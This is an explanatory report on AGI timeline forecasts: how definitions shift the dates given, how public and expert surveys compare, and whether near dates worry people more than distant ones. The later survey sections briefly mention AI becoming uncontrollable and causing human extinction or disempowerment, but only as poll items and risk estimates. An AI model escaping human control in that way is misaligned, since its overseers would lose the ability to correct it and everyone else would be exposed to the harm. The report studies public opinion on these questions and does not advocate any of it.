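# Why people react differently to near and distant dates for artificial general intelligence

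## What is an AGI timeline, and what counts as a reaction to one?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Researchers call a forecast of when it will arrive a timeline, and timelines have ranged from a few years to more than a century. They used to be a specialist concern, but now the heads of AI companies give dates in interviews, newspapers print them, and people with no particular interest in the technology have to decide whether and how to react to them.

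In the main experiment on whether people react differently to near and distant AGI dates, Menon and Zhang found mostly no effect. This is surprising, because it seems obvious that a date four years away should alarm people more than one eighty years away. Defining a timeline, and what counts as a reaction to one, helps explain how this could happen.

### AGI and its neighbours

Definitions of AGI differ. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, described AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a definition that the evaluation group METR lists alongside several others. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by researchers at Google DeepMind, defines five levels, and to reach the lowest, "Emerging", a system need only match an unskilled person at non-physical tasks. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, now uses a much stricter definition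 that requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that Hassabis would train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A system could outperform most office workers and still fail that test, so two people who agree about everything the technology will do may name quite different dates for AGI.

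Some people think the date has already passed. By January 2026 the writer Dean Ball had claimed that one of that winter's models was basically AGI, and Ajeya Cotra, a longtime AI forecasting researcher, had disputed this in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. In September OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched the model GPT-6 Astra. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and saying it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". A news report by Constantin (2026) left out most of this hedging in its title, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*.

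The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the word is still useful despite this vagueness. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), he compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can sensibly discuss when they will be inside the cloud, even though they won't be able to agree on the moment they entered it when the mist starts to thicken around them.

Surveys often ask about transformative AI instead, meaning AI that changes the economy and society as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra quantified this on the podcast AXRP (2021) as growth becoming ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years rather than about every twenty-five. Annual growth would rise from roughly 3% to roughly 32%. Superintelligence is a more demanding threshold still. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, describes it as AI far smarter than humans in most or all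 ways.

### How a spread of probabilities becomes one date

A careful timeline is a set of probabilities spread over many years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, publishes his in full, and Ord uses it to show how much information is lost when a forecast is summarized. Kokotajlo forecasts when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He considers 2028 the most likely single year, but he gives only a 27% chance that such AI will have arrived by then. His median is 2030, meaning he thinks it is as likely as not to have arrived by that year. He gives a 10% chance that it arrives before about 2027 and another 10% that it arrives after 2050.

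A reporter who needs a single date could justify either 2028 or 2030. Readers in 2026 would then come away with "in about four years", which Ord thinks nearly everyone would take to mean between three and five. They would not learn that the forecaster allows for a wait of 25 years or more. Ord also divides the same forecast by American presidential terms, which makes it harder to plan only for the most likely one: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that, and 24% for everything later.

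The gap between the forecast and the printed year matters because the public reacts to the printed year. Ord suspects that most people take a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. He offers no survey evidence, but his suspicion fits the reception of *AI 2027*. By the time of writing, Kokotajlo considered 2027 an early, illustrative case and no longer his median, but many outlets reported it as a precise prediction.

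Two people can also honestly describe the same forecast in ways that sound opposed, with one stressing that AI might transform the world within a few years and the other that it will more likely take ten or twenty. Ord holds both views. His median date for transformative AI is 2038, and the middle 80% of his probability distribution runs from three years away to a hundred. If "near" means within about ten years and "distant" means several decades to a century away, his forecast includes both.

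### How the dates moved

According to Cotra in Planned Obsolescence, people in the mid-2010s argued over whether AGI was more than a century away or might plausibly arrive in as little as 20 years. By 2026, even people fairly sceptical of the danger were giving timelines of ten years, five years, or "negative two months", meaning that AGI had already arrived.

Her own earlier work falls between those two points. For a report on what she called biological anchors, she asked how much it would cost to train an AI model as big as a human brain to do the hardest tasks humans do, and when that would become cheap enough for someone to try. The blog Cold Takes summarised her answer as a more than 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. A chart that Ord reproduces shows the average forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus falling from about 50 years away to about five in the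 space of five years.

Laboratory leaders have made some of the boldest forecasts. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. In June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) expected something similar if the trend linking computing power to capability held for another year or two. Hassabis told a Stanford audience, in a conversation published the same month (McDowell, 2026), that AGI would come around 2030, give or take a year. By October he was saying two to three years and "updating nearer and nearer", though Kanchwala notes that news outlets disagree about his earlier figures.

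Since 2023, Kokotajlo's forecast has shifted later, while that of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has shifted earlier, though Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work is still 2045. Some of the apparent shift may also come from differing definitions. Cotra observes that people with the shortest timelines, a year or two, are disproportionately likely to mean something less extreme by "AGI". A member of the public who hears "AGI by 2028" usually can't tell which meaning the speaker intends.

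### Four reactions that need not go together

Suppose a woman reads that AGI will probably arrive by 2030. She may or may not believe it. If she does, she may feel worried, hopeful or indifferent. She may want the government to step in, and she may act herself, such as by switching degrees, moving her savings or writing to her representative. These reactions don't always go together, since someone can accept the date without being frightened, or be frightened without wanting regulation or taking any action.

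Cotra's discussion of what happens after AGI gives the clearest example of how people can accept the same date and differ in how much it worries them. She asks readers of Planned Obsolescence to imagine that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who develop physical technology. Some people expect centuries' worth of new technology to follow within months. Others expect the world to be unrecognisable after a few years. Many, she suspects, expect no great break at all, and think AGI will be the next invention that keeps the richest economies growing at 2% a year, or perhaps adds half a percentage point. These groups disagree enormously about how dangerous AGI is and whether to slow down. Cotra is guessing at what the sceptics think and hasn't polled them, but the position she describes is coherent, and anyone who holds it could believe AGI will arrive in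 2028 without being alarmed.

Worry and policy support also separate. Hassabis told his Stanford audience that the public is right to be concerned, and that he wants some form of government involvement, provided it can adapt quickly. Yet according to Kanchwala he has also said that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". Amodei's case is more instructive, because he changed his mind about a policy and explained why. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that slowing AI down made little sense in 2023, since the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them with the extra months. By September 2026 he thought the time would be useful, and he wanted it. His worry had grown too, but whether he backed the measure depended partly on whether he thought it would accomplish anything. (Both men run companies that such rules would bind, so their opinions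 on regulation have other sources as well.)

As for action, Ord expects many government ministers to hear that the timing is uncertain and then pick the date that suits them. He likens them to a mayor who believes experts that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as before because they also find it credible that it won't. Ord himself did act on a near date. After publishing *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, he decided there was too little time left to write another. He now thinks this was a mistake, because a book needs about five years to have an effect and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the project would keep about 80% of its expected value. Asking him only how worried he felt would not have revealed that a near date had changed his work for a while.

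Researchers measure belief by asking for a year or a probability, worry by using a rating scale, and policy support by describing a particular policy and asking whether people favour it. Behaviour is harder to measure because most surveys can record only what people say they would do.

### What changes when the date changes

A forty-year-old in 2026 could be told that AGI will arrive in 2030, four years away, or in 2100, seventy-four years away. The obvious difference is the delay, and people commonly give less weight to more distant events, whatever they are.

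The date also determines whether she can expect to be alive when AGI arrives. She will almost certainly be alive at 44 but almost certainly not at 114, so any concern she has about 2100 has to be for other people.

Her reaction also depends on whether she believes the forecast. If her last four years were fairly ordinary, she may find it hard to believe that the world will change beyond recognition in the next four, and she may wonder what the speaker stands to gain. Hassabis, who has given near dates himself, told the Stanford audience that some of his peers were "way too certain" and that the public was probably picking up on ulterior motives such as raising money. Near dates also put a forecaster's credibility at risk, while people who now predict AGI in 2100 are unlikely to be alive if they are proved wrong. Ord warns that when a named year passes without AGI, people will dismiss whoever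 named it, and perhaps the wider community around them.

The date also determines how much time is left to prepare. Amodei points out that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI can go from an amusing toy to something that reshapes every area of policy. Founding a research field or building a political movement takes even longer, though if AGI arrived in 2100 there would be time to do all of this several times over.

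These differences can affect reactions in opposite ways. A short delay and a good chance of living to see the event should make 2030 weigh more heavily than 2100, while doubt about the forecast should make it weigh less. A shortage of time could either spur her to act at once or persuade her that acting is pointless. If these effects roughly cancel, the average reaction to the two dates could be almost identical even though the date mattered a great deal. So if a study finds no difference between near and distant dates, people may have ignored the date, or it may have had opposing effects on them. Later sections separately test the effects of the delay, the chance of being alive, the believability of the forecast and the time left to prepare.

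### What a poll can show, and what takes an experiment

If its sample is good, a poll can show how many adults expect AGI within ten years and how many are worried, and repeated polls can show whether those numbers are rising. A poll can also show that two answers go together, but not why. In an invented example, 60% of people who expect AGI soon are worried, compared with 40% of those who expect it late. Expecting AGI soon may cause worry, or anxious people may be quicker to believe that a frightening thing is close. People who use AI all day at work may also be both more impressed by it and more uneasy about it, which could produce the same pattern even if the expected date had no effect on worry.

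A survey experiment can test whether the date itself changes people's reactions. Researchers might randomly assign half of a thousand people to read that experts expect AGI around 2030, and the other half to read that experts expect it around 2100. Random assignment spreads anxious people and heavy AI users about evenly across the groups, so if one group ends up clearly more worried, the text caused the difference. With 500 people in each group and about half of them worried, the measured difference can easily be off by six percentage points in either direction by chance. An experiment of that size that finds no difference therefore rules out a large effect, but not one of three points.

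Experiments have weaknesses too. Participants read a paragraph or two and answer within minutes, which is a poor imitation of seeing headlines for months. They may not believe what they read, or they may already hold firm views because they have heard about AGI many times.

An experiment that changes only the year also changes the delay, the odds of being alive, the believability of the forecast and the time to prepare, so it measures their combined effect. To isolate believability, a researcher would have to keep the year fixed and vary who makes the forecast. To isolate the time to prepare, she might keep the year fixed and vary what participants read about how long the preparations take. Researchers can't assign people an age, so the closest they can come to isolating the chance of being alive is to give the same date to people of 25 and people of 75 and compare their answers, although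 the two groups also differ in many other ways.

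## When does the public expect AGI to arrive?

The answer depends heavily on how researchers ask the question. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports that in 2024 nearly 72% of Swedes thought AI would never do every type of job as well as people can. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) reports that a year later 49% of American adults expected AI as good as skilled human experts within two years. The two surveys described different kinds of AI and handled the answer "never" differently, and choices like these can move the typical answer by decades. They could produce a gap this large on their own, though Swedes may also be more sceptical than Americans, and opinions can shift in a year.

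### American guesses in 2018 and 2023

In 2018, four years before ChatGPT, GovAI, a research group that studies AI policy, asked 2,000 Americans about "high-level machine intelligence". The definition they read, from GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, was machines that can do "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today better than the median human", including asking subtle common-sense questions, as a travel agent has to. The median estimates of the probability that such machines would exist were 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068.

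GovAI fitted a smooth curve through each person's three answers and averaged the curves to get a single date. For the American public in 2018, the average reached a 50% chance in 2026. The same procedure gave 2061, 35 years later, for AI researchers who had answered a similar question in 2016. Technical training made little difference to the public's forecast for 2028. The 195 respondents with a computer science or engineering degree gave a median chance of 50% by that year.

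A median of 54% is somewhat suspect, because a person with no idea might well pick a number near the middle of the scale. But respondents gave higher probabilities for later years, so they weren't answering 50% to everything. The format also made it awkward to say that the technology would never arrive, since anyone who believed this had to enter a very low number three times. Few people did this, and three-quarters of the sample put the chance by 2068 at 70% or more.

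*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports on the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which covered 1,232 US adults in late 2021 and 1,169 in April and May 2023, after ChatGPT's release. A supplementary wave of 1,099 people, from May to July 2023, included questions about AGI. Excluding those who said never, the median forecast was two years for AGI and five for superintelligence, which, taken literally, meant 2025 and 2028.

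Some of these respondents may have thought that existing chatbots nearly qualified as AGI. Anthis and colleagues found that in the same year, one in five American adults believed some AI systems were already sentient, meaning able to have good and bad experiences. For people who believe that, predicting AGI in two years isn't especially bold.

### What happens to the people who say "never"

The AIMS figures are conditional medians, meaning the middle forecast among only those who think the event will happen. The Swedish survey best shows how much this restriction matters, because its full spread of answers is public.

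Fors Connolly and colleagues invited a random sample of 4,046 Swedish adults to take a survey and got 1,026 responses between June and October 2024, first online and then on paper. They asked whether AI development would produce computers or robots able to do "all types of jobs as well as humans". Those who said yes then chose one of six time periods. The first column of figures below gives the answers of the 938 people who answered fully. The second covers only those who said yes, and gives the percentage who chose each period or an earlier one.

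| When AI will do all jobs as well as humans | Share of all respondents | Running total among believers |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 0.7% | 2% |
| 1–5 years | 4.1% | 17% |
| 6–10 years | 8.3% | 46% |
| 11–15 years | 6.7% | 70% |
| 16–20 years | 3.1% | 81% |
| More than 20 years | 5.4% | 100% |
| Never | 71.6% | – |

Among Swedes who expect AGI, the median forecast is 11 to 15 years away, or roughly 2035 to 2039 counting from 2024. Among all 938 respondents, the median answer is "never", which well over half of them chose. A newspaper could truthfully report that most Swedes think AGI is impossible, or that nearly half of the Swedes who expect AGI think it will arrive within ten years. The two stories would give readers opposite impressions of Swedish opinion, even though they draw on the same survey.

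The paper's abstract describes AGI as something respondents projected "beyond 20 years", but in the paper's own figures only 5.4% chose that answer, and 13.1% chose ten years or less.

Conditional medians can also mislead when compared over time. Suppose half of the Swedes who said "never" came to believe that AI would do all jobs, but in more than 20 years. The share of believers would rise from 28% to 64%, but the median among them would move from 11–15 years to more than 20. Anyone who followed only the conditional median would wrongly conclude that Swedes had become more sceptical.

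Many of these respondents also gave a weaker answer than "never". They could say only that AI will lead to such machines or that it will not, with no "don't know" option, and the researchers counted everyone who chose "will not" as saying never. That group must include people who think such machines are impossible, but it probably also includes people who find them unlikely, or who had never considered the question and picked the answer that sounded less like science fiction.

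The Swedes' doubts about AGI didn't extend to AI in general. In the same survey, 57% expected very significant medical advances from AI within ten years, and 28% expected a very large increase in unemployment in that time, more than twice the share who expected machines that can do every job. Many Swedes evidently think AI can cause mass unemployment without being anything like AGI, which is a coherent view. A survey about AGI alone will therefore miss much of what people expect AI to do to their lives.

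### What the Americans had just read

For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the polling firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI. Respondents saw "expert-level AI" described as autonomous systems that "perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks", such as running original research projects, diagnosing patients and teaching university courses. They saw "superhuman AI" described as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks".

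Respondents could say that each kind of AI already existed, choose one of five periods from 1–2 years to more than 20, or answer "never" or "not sure". Forty-nine percent expected expert-level AI within two years, and the same share expected superhuman AI within five. Very few chose "never" for either. The 49% for expert-level AI presumably includes respondents who thought it already existed, and their answers aren't forecasts.

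The American wording set a lower bar than the Swedish one. An AI could handle a "wide range of tasks" and still fail at some, and the examples were all office or professional work, while "all types of jobs" includes plumbing and childcare. The surveys also offered "never" differently. Swedish respondents first had to decide whether such machines would ever come, and only those who said yes saw dates. In the American survey, "never" was one of eight choices, listed after six in which AI did reach the level described.

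The Americans had also just read that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were working on expert-level AI. In the description of superhuman AI, they read that many researchers thought it could follow within months or even weeks. This very likely affected the dates people chose, though they didn't accept everything they read. Bryson Gillette notes that few respondents thought expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI.

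The survey can't separate the effects of the easier definition, the answer format and the briefing. But it does show that about half of Americans expect advanced AI very soon when they read a concrete description of it and have a full range of answers. If people who said "never" or "not sure" are excluded, as the AIMS analysis excluded those who said "never", the median forecast for expert-level AI is almost certainly within two years.

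### Two definitions, 69 years apart

AI researchers' forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences or journals. According to a summary by Fors Connolly and colleagues, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at all tasks, at lower cost, by 2047. When the question was about all occupations becoming fully automatable, the 50% date was 2116.

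An occupation is largely a bundle of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it's difficult to see why they would need another 69 years to do every occupation. Licensing laws and customers who prefer a human don't explain the gap, because the question was whether automation would be possible, not whether anyone would adopt it. More likely, respondents think of the sort of thing computers already do when they read "all tasks", and of nurses and judges when they read "all occupations".

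These forecasts are more than three years old, and AI has since advanced so quickly that neither date is a good guide to what researchers think now. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that the date for tasks has been reported far more widely than the date for occupations, and proposes combining the two into one estimate, partly to make selective quotation harder. A member of the public who heard about this survey probably heard that experts expected human-level AI in the 2040s, and not that the survey also produced a date in the next century.

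The gap between expert forecasts for tasks and for occupations also helps interpret the Swedish results. Fors Connolly and colleagues point out that their question about "all types of jobs" closely resembles the occupation wording, which drew the much later forecast from experts. Swedes might have sounded much less sceptical if asked about tasks.

The effect of wording on experts' answers in 2023 also weakens an argument about the 2018 American survey. The public's date in that survey was 35 years earlier than the experts', but the experts had answered about machines better than all humans at all tasks. GovAI considered whether the different definitions could explain the gap and thought it was too large for that. But the wording effect among experts in 2023 was almost twice as big. GovAI also pointed to a 2017 pilot survey, in which the public made similar guesses under a different definition.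 That definition required only the intelligence of "an average human being", so it was also easier to meet than the experts' one. The public may still have been more bullish than the experts in 2018, but how much more is unknown.

Dates on forecasting sites also depend on how AGI is defined. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026 forecasters on Metaculus gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Both dates had moved two years later over the previous year. Metaculus's definition includes general robotic abilities, which 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, considers too strict because robotics lags behind the rest of AI. A forecast for office work alone would probably be earlier.

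### The public beside the experts in 2026

The most careful recent comparison comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with exceptional records at predicting events). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the panel's eighth survey wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

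The panel's definition of AGI is demanding. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panellists estimated the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and when this would happen if it did. The median expert gave an 80% chance, with a conditional median of 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047.

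Here, too, the conditional date is earlier than the overall one. If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving this century, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 given that it does, its overall chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance has to reach 62.5%. Experts put the conditional chance at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the overall median is around 2057. This is approximate, because the median answers to different questions may come from different people. The experts may also expect the technology itself somewhat earlier, because a majority of the panel has to agree that AGI exists, and people can argue about that for years.

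The published results don't include an AGI date for the public, so the clearest comparison comes from panellists' forecasts of when AI would succeed 80% of the time on programming tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median forecast was 2037 among the public, 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters.

This question refers to a benchmark run by METR, whose *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the hours measure how long a task takes a skilled human, not how long the AI works on it. The tasks are mostly self-contained software problems that a computer can mark. An eight-hour score therefore doesn't mean that AI can do a programmer's daily job, which involves other people, partly remembered context and goals that are not fully specified.

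AI has almost certainly passed the eight-hour mark already. When the panel's survey opened in April, the best score at 80% reliability was an hour and a half. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, which scored three hours and six minutes, the Forecasting Research Institute notes. Scores on METR's original chart doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that pace, models would have made the remaining 1.4 or so doublings to eight hours by about late October. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam uses other benchmark scores to estimate a figure of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September.

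A direct measurement is harder to get. By May, METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that those capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models still did badly on some that required judgment. For example, Newsroom America reports that METR's staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

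Naam thinks the benchmark badly overstates what AI can do at work. He calculates that 26.7 hours is 133 times the figure OpenAI found for real tasks inside the company (about twelve minutes) and 177 times Google's (about nine minutes). This is a serious objection to using the benchmark to predict AGI, but the panel's forecasts were about the benchmark itself. All three groups expected slower progress on it than occurred, and the public was off by more than a decade. The panel hasn't yet published newer AGI dates to show whether these errors changed anyone's mind. The next wave, covered in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, was about catastrophes, cybercrime and government restrictions.

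The public gave much earlier dates than experts in 2018, but later dates than experts for software in 2026. The type of question seems to explain this better than a shift in opinion over those eight years, because only months before the panel's survey, half of Americans said in a Bryson Gillette poll that expert-level AI was at most two years away. People seem to give early dates for a broad, vivid idea, such as a machine as capable as an expert, and late dates for an unfamiliar technical threshold.

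### How firmly do people hold these expectations?

The public probably doesn't hold its expected dates very firmly, and some of the best evidence comes from the panel's public members. Their median forecast for the end of 2026 was a score of three hours, double the figure at the start of the survey. Yet their median date for eight hours was 2037. Together, these forecasts imply that AI would double its score in about eight months and then take more than ten years to improve by a factor of less than three. Many members probably treated the two questions separately and gave a plausible-sounding answer to each, though some may have had a reason to expect such a sudden slowdown.

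In a similarly odd result, about 34% of the Swedish respondents thought AI would lead to "superintelligent machines that become impossible for humans to control", but only 28% thought it would produce machines able to do all jobs as well as humans. The two views are compatible, since a machine could escape human control without being able to do every job, but few respondents are likely to have reasoned that way. They may have agreed more readily with the first statement because uncontrollable superintelligence is familiar from films.

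The dates Swedes predicted also had little to do with what they knew. Education and gender had no significant correlation with any of the dates. People who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly predicted slightly later dates for superintelligence (a correlation of 0.14), and older people predicted slightly earlier ones. Fors Connolly and colleagues say it's unclear how informed the public's guesses are.

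However, among Swedes who expected both developments, those who gave an early date for machines doing all jobs strongly tended to give an early one for superintelligence too (a correlation of 0.70). Many people seem to have a general sense of whether AI is moving fast or slowly, and to turn it into a number when a researcher asks for one. The American surveys fit this too. In 2023 the median answer among believers was two years for AGI, and in autumn 2025, when those two years were up, about half of respondents said two years for expert-level AI. The samples and definitions differed, so this isn't proof, but it's what one would expect if people mean "soon" rather than a particular year.

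The public's sense of how important AI will be may be fairly stable. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to rate how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. After nine months of rapid progress in AI, the public's average had risen only from 7.18 to 7.25, while the superforecasters' had risen from 7.50 to 7.89. An average can hide people changing their minds in opposite directions, though, and someone can be sure that AI matters without having a settled view of when AGI will arrive.

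When people are unsure of the date they expect AGI to arrive, polls are a poor way to find out whether that date affects how they feel. If many respondents make up a year on the spot, some who think of AGI as close will give distant dates, and vice versa. Any real difference in worry between the two groups will then look smaller than it is.

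## Does telling people that AGI is near worry them more than telling them it is far?

The best evidence so far suggests that telling people AGI is near worries them little or no more than telling them it is far. In March 2024, two political scientists, Baobao Zhang at Syracuse University and Anil Menon at the University of California, Merced (UC Merced), gave randomly chosen groups of Americans different dates for the same development. People who read a near date were generally no more worried than people who read a distant one. But Menon and Zhang asked about jobs, and people who fear AGI often fear something much worse than job losses.

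### Three dates for the same job losses

Menon and Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to four groups. Three groups read a short text about "transformative AI", in which experts predicted that advances in machine learning and robotics could replace people in a wide range of professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. The predicted date was 2026, 2030 or 2060, then two, six and thirty-six years away. The fourth group, the control, got no timeline.

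Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, and said how confident they were. They also rated their worry about job loss and said whether they supported various policies, including a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), limits on automation, funding for retraining and more money for AI research. The experiment therefore measured belief, worry and policy support separately, but it did not measure what people did.

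Shorter timelines generally didn't increase concern about job loss or support for basic income, limits on automation or retraining, according to the abstract of Menon and Zhang's article in *The Journal of Politics*, reproduced in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025). Taken together, the three groups that read that AI would take people's jobs were somewhat more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but their policy preferences were no different. Moving the date from 2060 to 2026 had no clear further effect.

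The result for policy fits Zhang's earlier paper, *No Rage Against the Machines: Threat of Automation Does Not Change Policy Preferences* (2022).

UC Merced's press release *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that, of the three texts, only the one naming 2060 significantly raised worry by itself. This may be because readers found that date more credible.

The same release also contradicts the paper. Near the top, it says shorter timelines made people "slightly more anxious" about losing their jobs. Further down, it says people who read that the breakthroughs were imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those who read distant dates, which agrees with the abstract. The abstract is the version to trust because it is Menon and Zhang's own summary of their results. The release's writer probably mistook the pooled effect, which includes the 2060 text, for an effect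 of short timelines. This is some reason to be careful with the detail about 2060 too, but it is specific and conflicts with the release's own opening, so it's unlikely to be the same kind of mistake.

### How large an effect could the experiment have missed?

UC Merced calls the pooled increase in worry modest, and Menon and Zhang's experiment could easily have missed a small effect of the date. If the four groups were equal in size, each had 610 people. With groups of that size, chance alone can easily put two groups 0.11 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread). On an evenly split yes-or-no question, that is a difference of nearly six percentage points.

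Pooling the three texts compares about 1,830 people who read one with 610 who didn't, which reduces chance differences to about 0.09 standard deviations. This may be why the texts had a detectable effect together, although two of them did not when tested separately.

The 2060 result doesn't show that distant dates worry people more than near ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the 2060 text raised worry by 0.13 SDs and the other two raised it by 0.08 each. The first effect would be significant and the other two wouldn't, while the pooled effect, just under 0.10, would also be significant. But the difference between the near and distant texts would be only 0.05 SDs, which could easily arise by chance. These numbers would fit every reported finding even though the date hardly mattered.

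The safest reading is that all three texts worried people slightly and that any difference between them was small. The findings would also be consistent with the 2060 text raising worry by 0.25 SDs and the other two by 0.02 each. But most people would expect the opposite, so Menon and Zhang would probably have mentioned such a result in the abstract.

### Hearing a date and believing it

The texts also did little to change when people expected AI to take jobs. According to UC Merced, participants who read about the rapid progress of generative AI predicted automation somewhat sooner, but the dates they read did not meaningfully change their forecasts. Menon and Zhang describe Americans' beliefs about automation as "stubborn".

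This limits what the experiment can show about how believing AGI is near affects worry. Suppose expecting AGI twenty years sooner would raise a person's worry by half an SD, a large increase. If a short text brings her expected date forward by only two years, her worry should rise by about 0.05 SDs, and an experiment of this size would most likely not detect that. So Menon and Zhang have good evidence that naming a near date in a short text doesn't alarm people much, but much weaker evidence about people who come to believe the date.

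An hour of argument can change people's views more than a paragraph can, at least with a willing audience. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke and took questions at Harvard in March 2026. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared 89 people's answers from before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would drive humanity extinct or permanently disempower it rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs.

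The study had no control group and did not vary the date given for AGI. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study. The study still suggests that newcomers will revise their beliefs about AI if they get enough time and argument. Changing their policy views may take more. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on two other risks. Several minutes of personalised writing made both feel closer but clearly raised policy support on only one.

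### How far the result stretches

Job loss stops being a threat to people once they retire. A participant who was 40 in 2024 will be 76 in 2060 and probably retired, so for her the 2060 text was mostly about other people's jobs. Extinction, however, would kill her whether it came in 2026 or 2060, so the results for job loss can't be assumed to apply to it.

People can also worry about losing work without expecting to lose it soon. In a survey of 6,594 people in March 2026, Blue Rose Research (2026) found that voters were concerned about AI job losses even though they didn't see them as an immediate threat. If that was already true in 2024, a nearer date may not have given people any more reason to worry.

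Menon and Zhang surveyed people only once, so they couldn't track how anyone's views changed. The nearest of their dates, 2026, has also now arrived. In March 2024, it was a bold prediction about a technology that many participants had barely used. Researchers repeating the experiment today would have to use a later year, such as 2028, and the public has changed too. By autumn 2025, about half of Americans polled by Bryson Gillette said expert-level AI was at most two years away. Many of them would learn nothing new from a text naming 2028, though they might also doubt it less than the original participants doubted the 2026 text.

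General attitudes to AI changed little in the first year after the experiment. *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)*, the second round of a survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, found them largely the same in February to April 2025 as in July to September 2024. Between the two rounds, Dario Amodei made his forecast of 2026 or 2027. The survey gives no sign that nearer dates from the industry were alarming people, but this is weak evidence because most Americans probably never heard the forecast.

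### Extinction within ten years, or within fifty

An older poll comes closest to comparing dates for extinction. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 US adults how likely AI was to cause human extinction within ten years and within fifty. After adjusting the answers to match the US population, it estimated that 9% thought extinction at least moderately likely within ten years and 22% within fifty. A YouGov poll from about the same time set no time limit, and 44% called extinction very or somewhat likely, but its answer options were also different.

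These figures show that in 2023, roughly 13% of adults considered extinction from AI moderately likely within fifty years but not within ten. They made up more than half of everyone who took the danger seriously over fifty years. This doesn't mean that distant dangers trouble people more. Fifty years include the first ten, so anyone who answers consistently has to consider extinction at least as likely over the longer period.

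Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried in daily life about AI's negative effects on themselves and society, and estimated that 72% worried little or not at all. People who worried more tended to expect AI to do more harm than good overall, and this link was stronger than the one between worry and a belief in extinction. Rethink Priorities suggests that harms like job loss are easier to picture, or that people feel more able to adapt to them and so think about them more. It didn't test either explanation, and a general question about good and harm may simply cover more kinds of concern.

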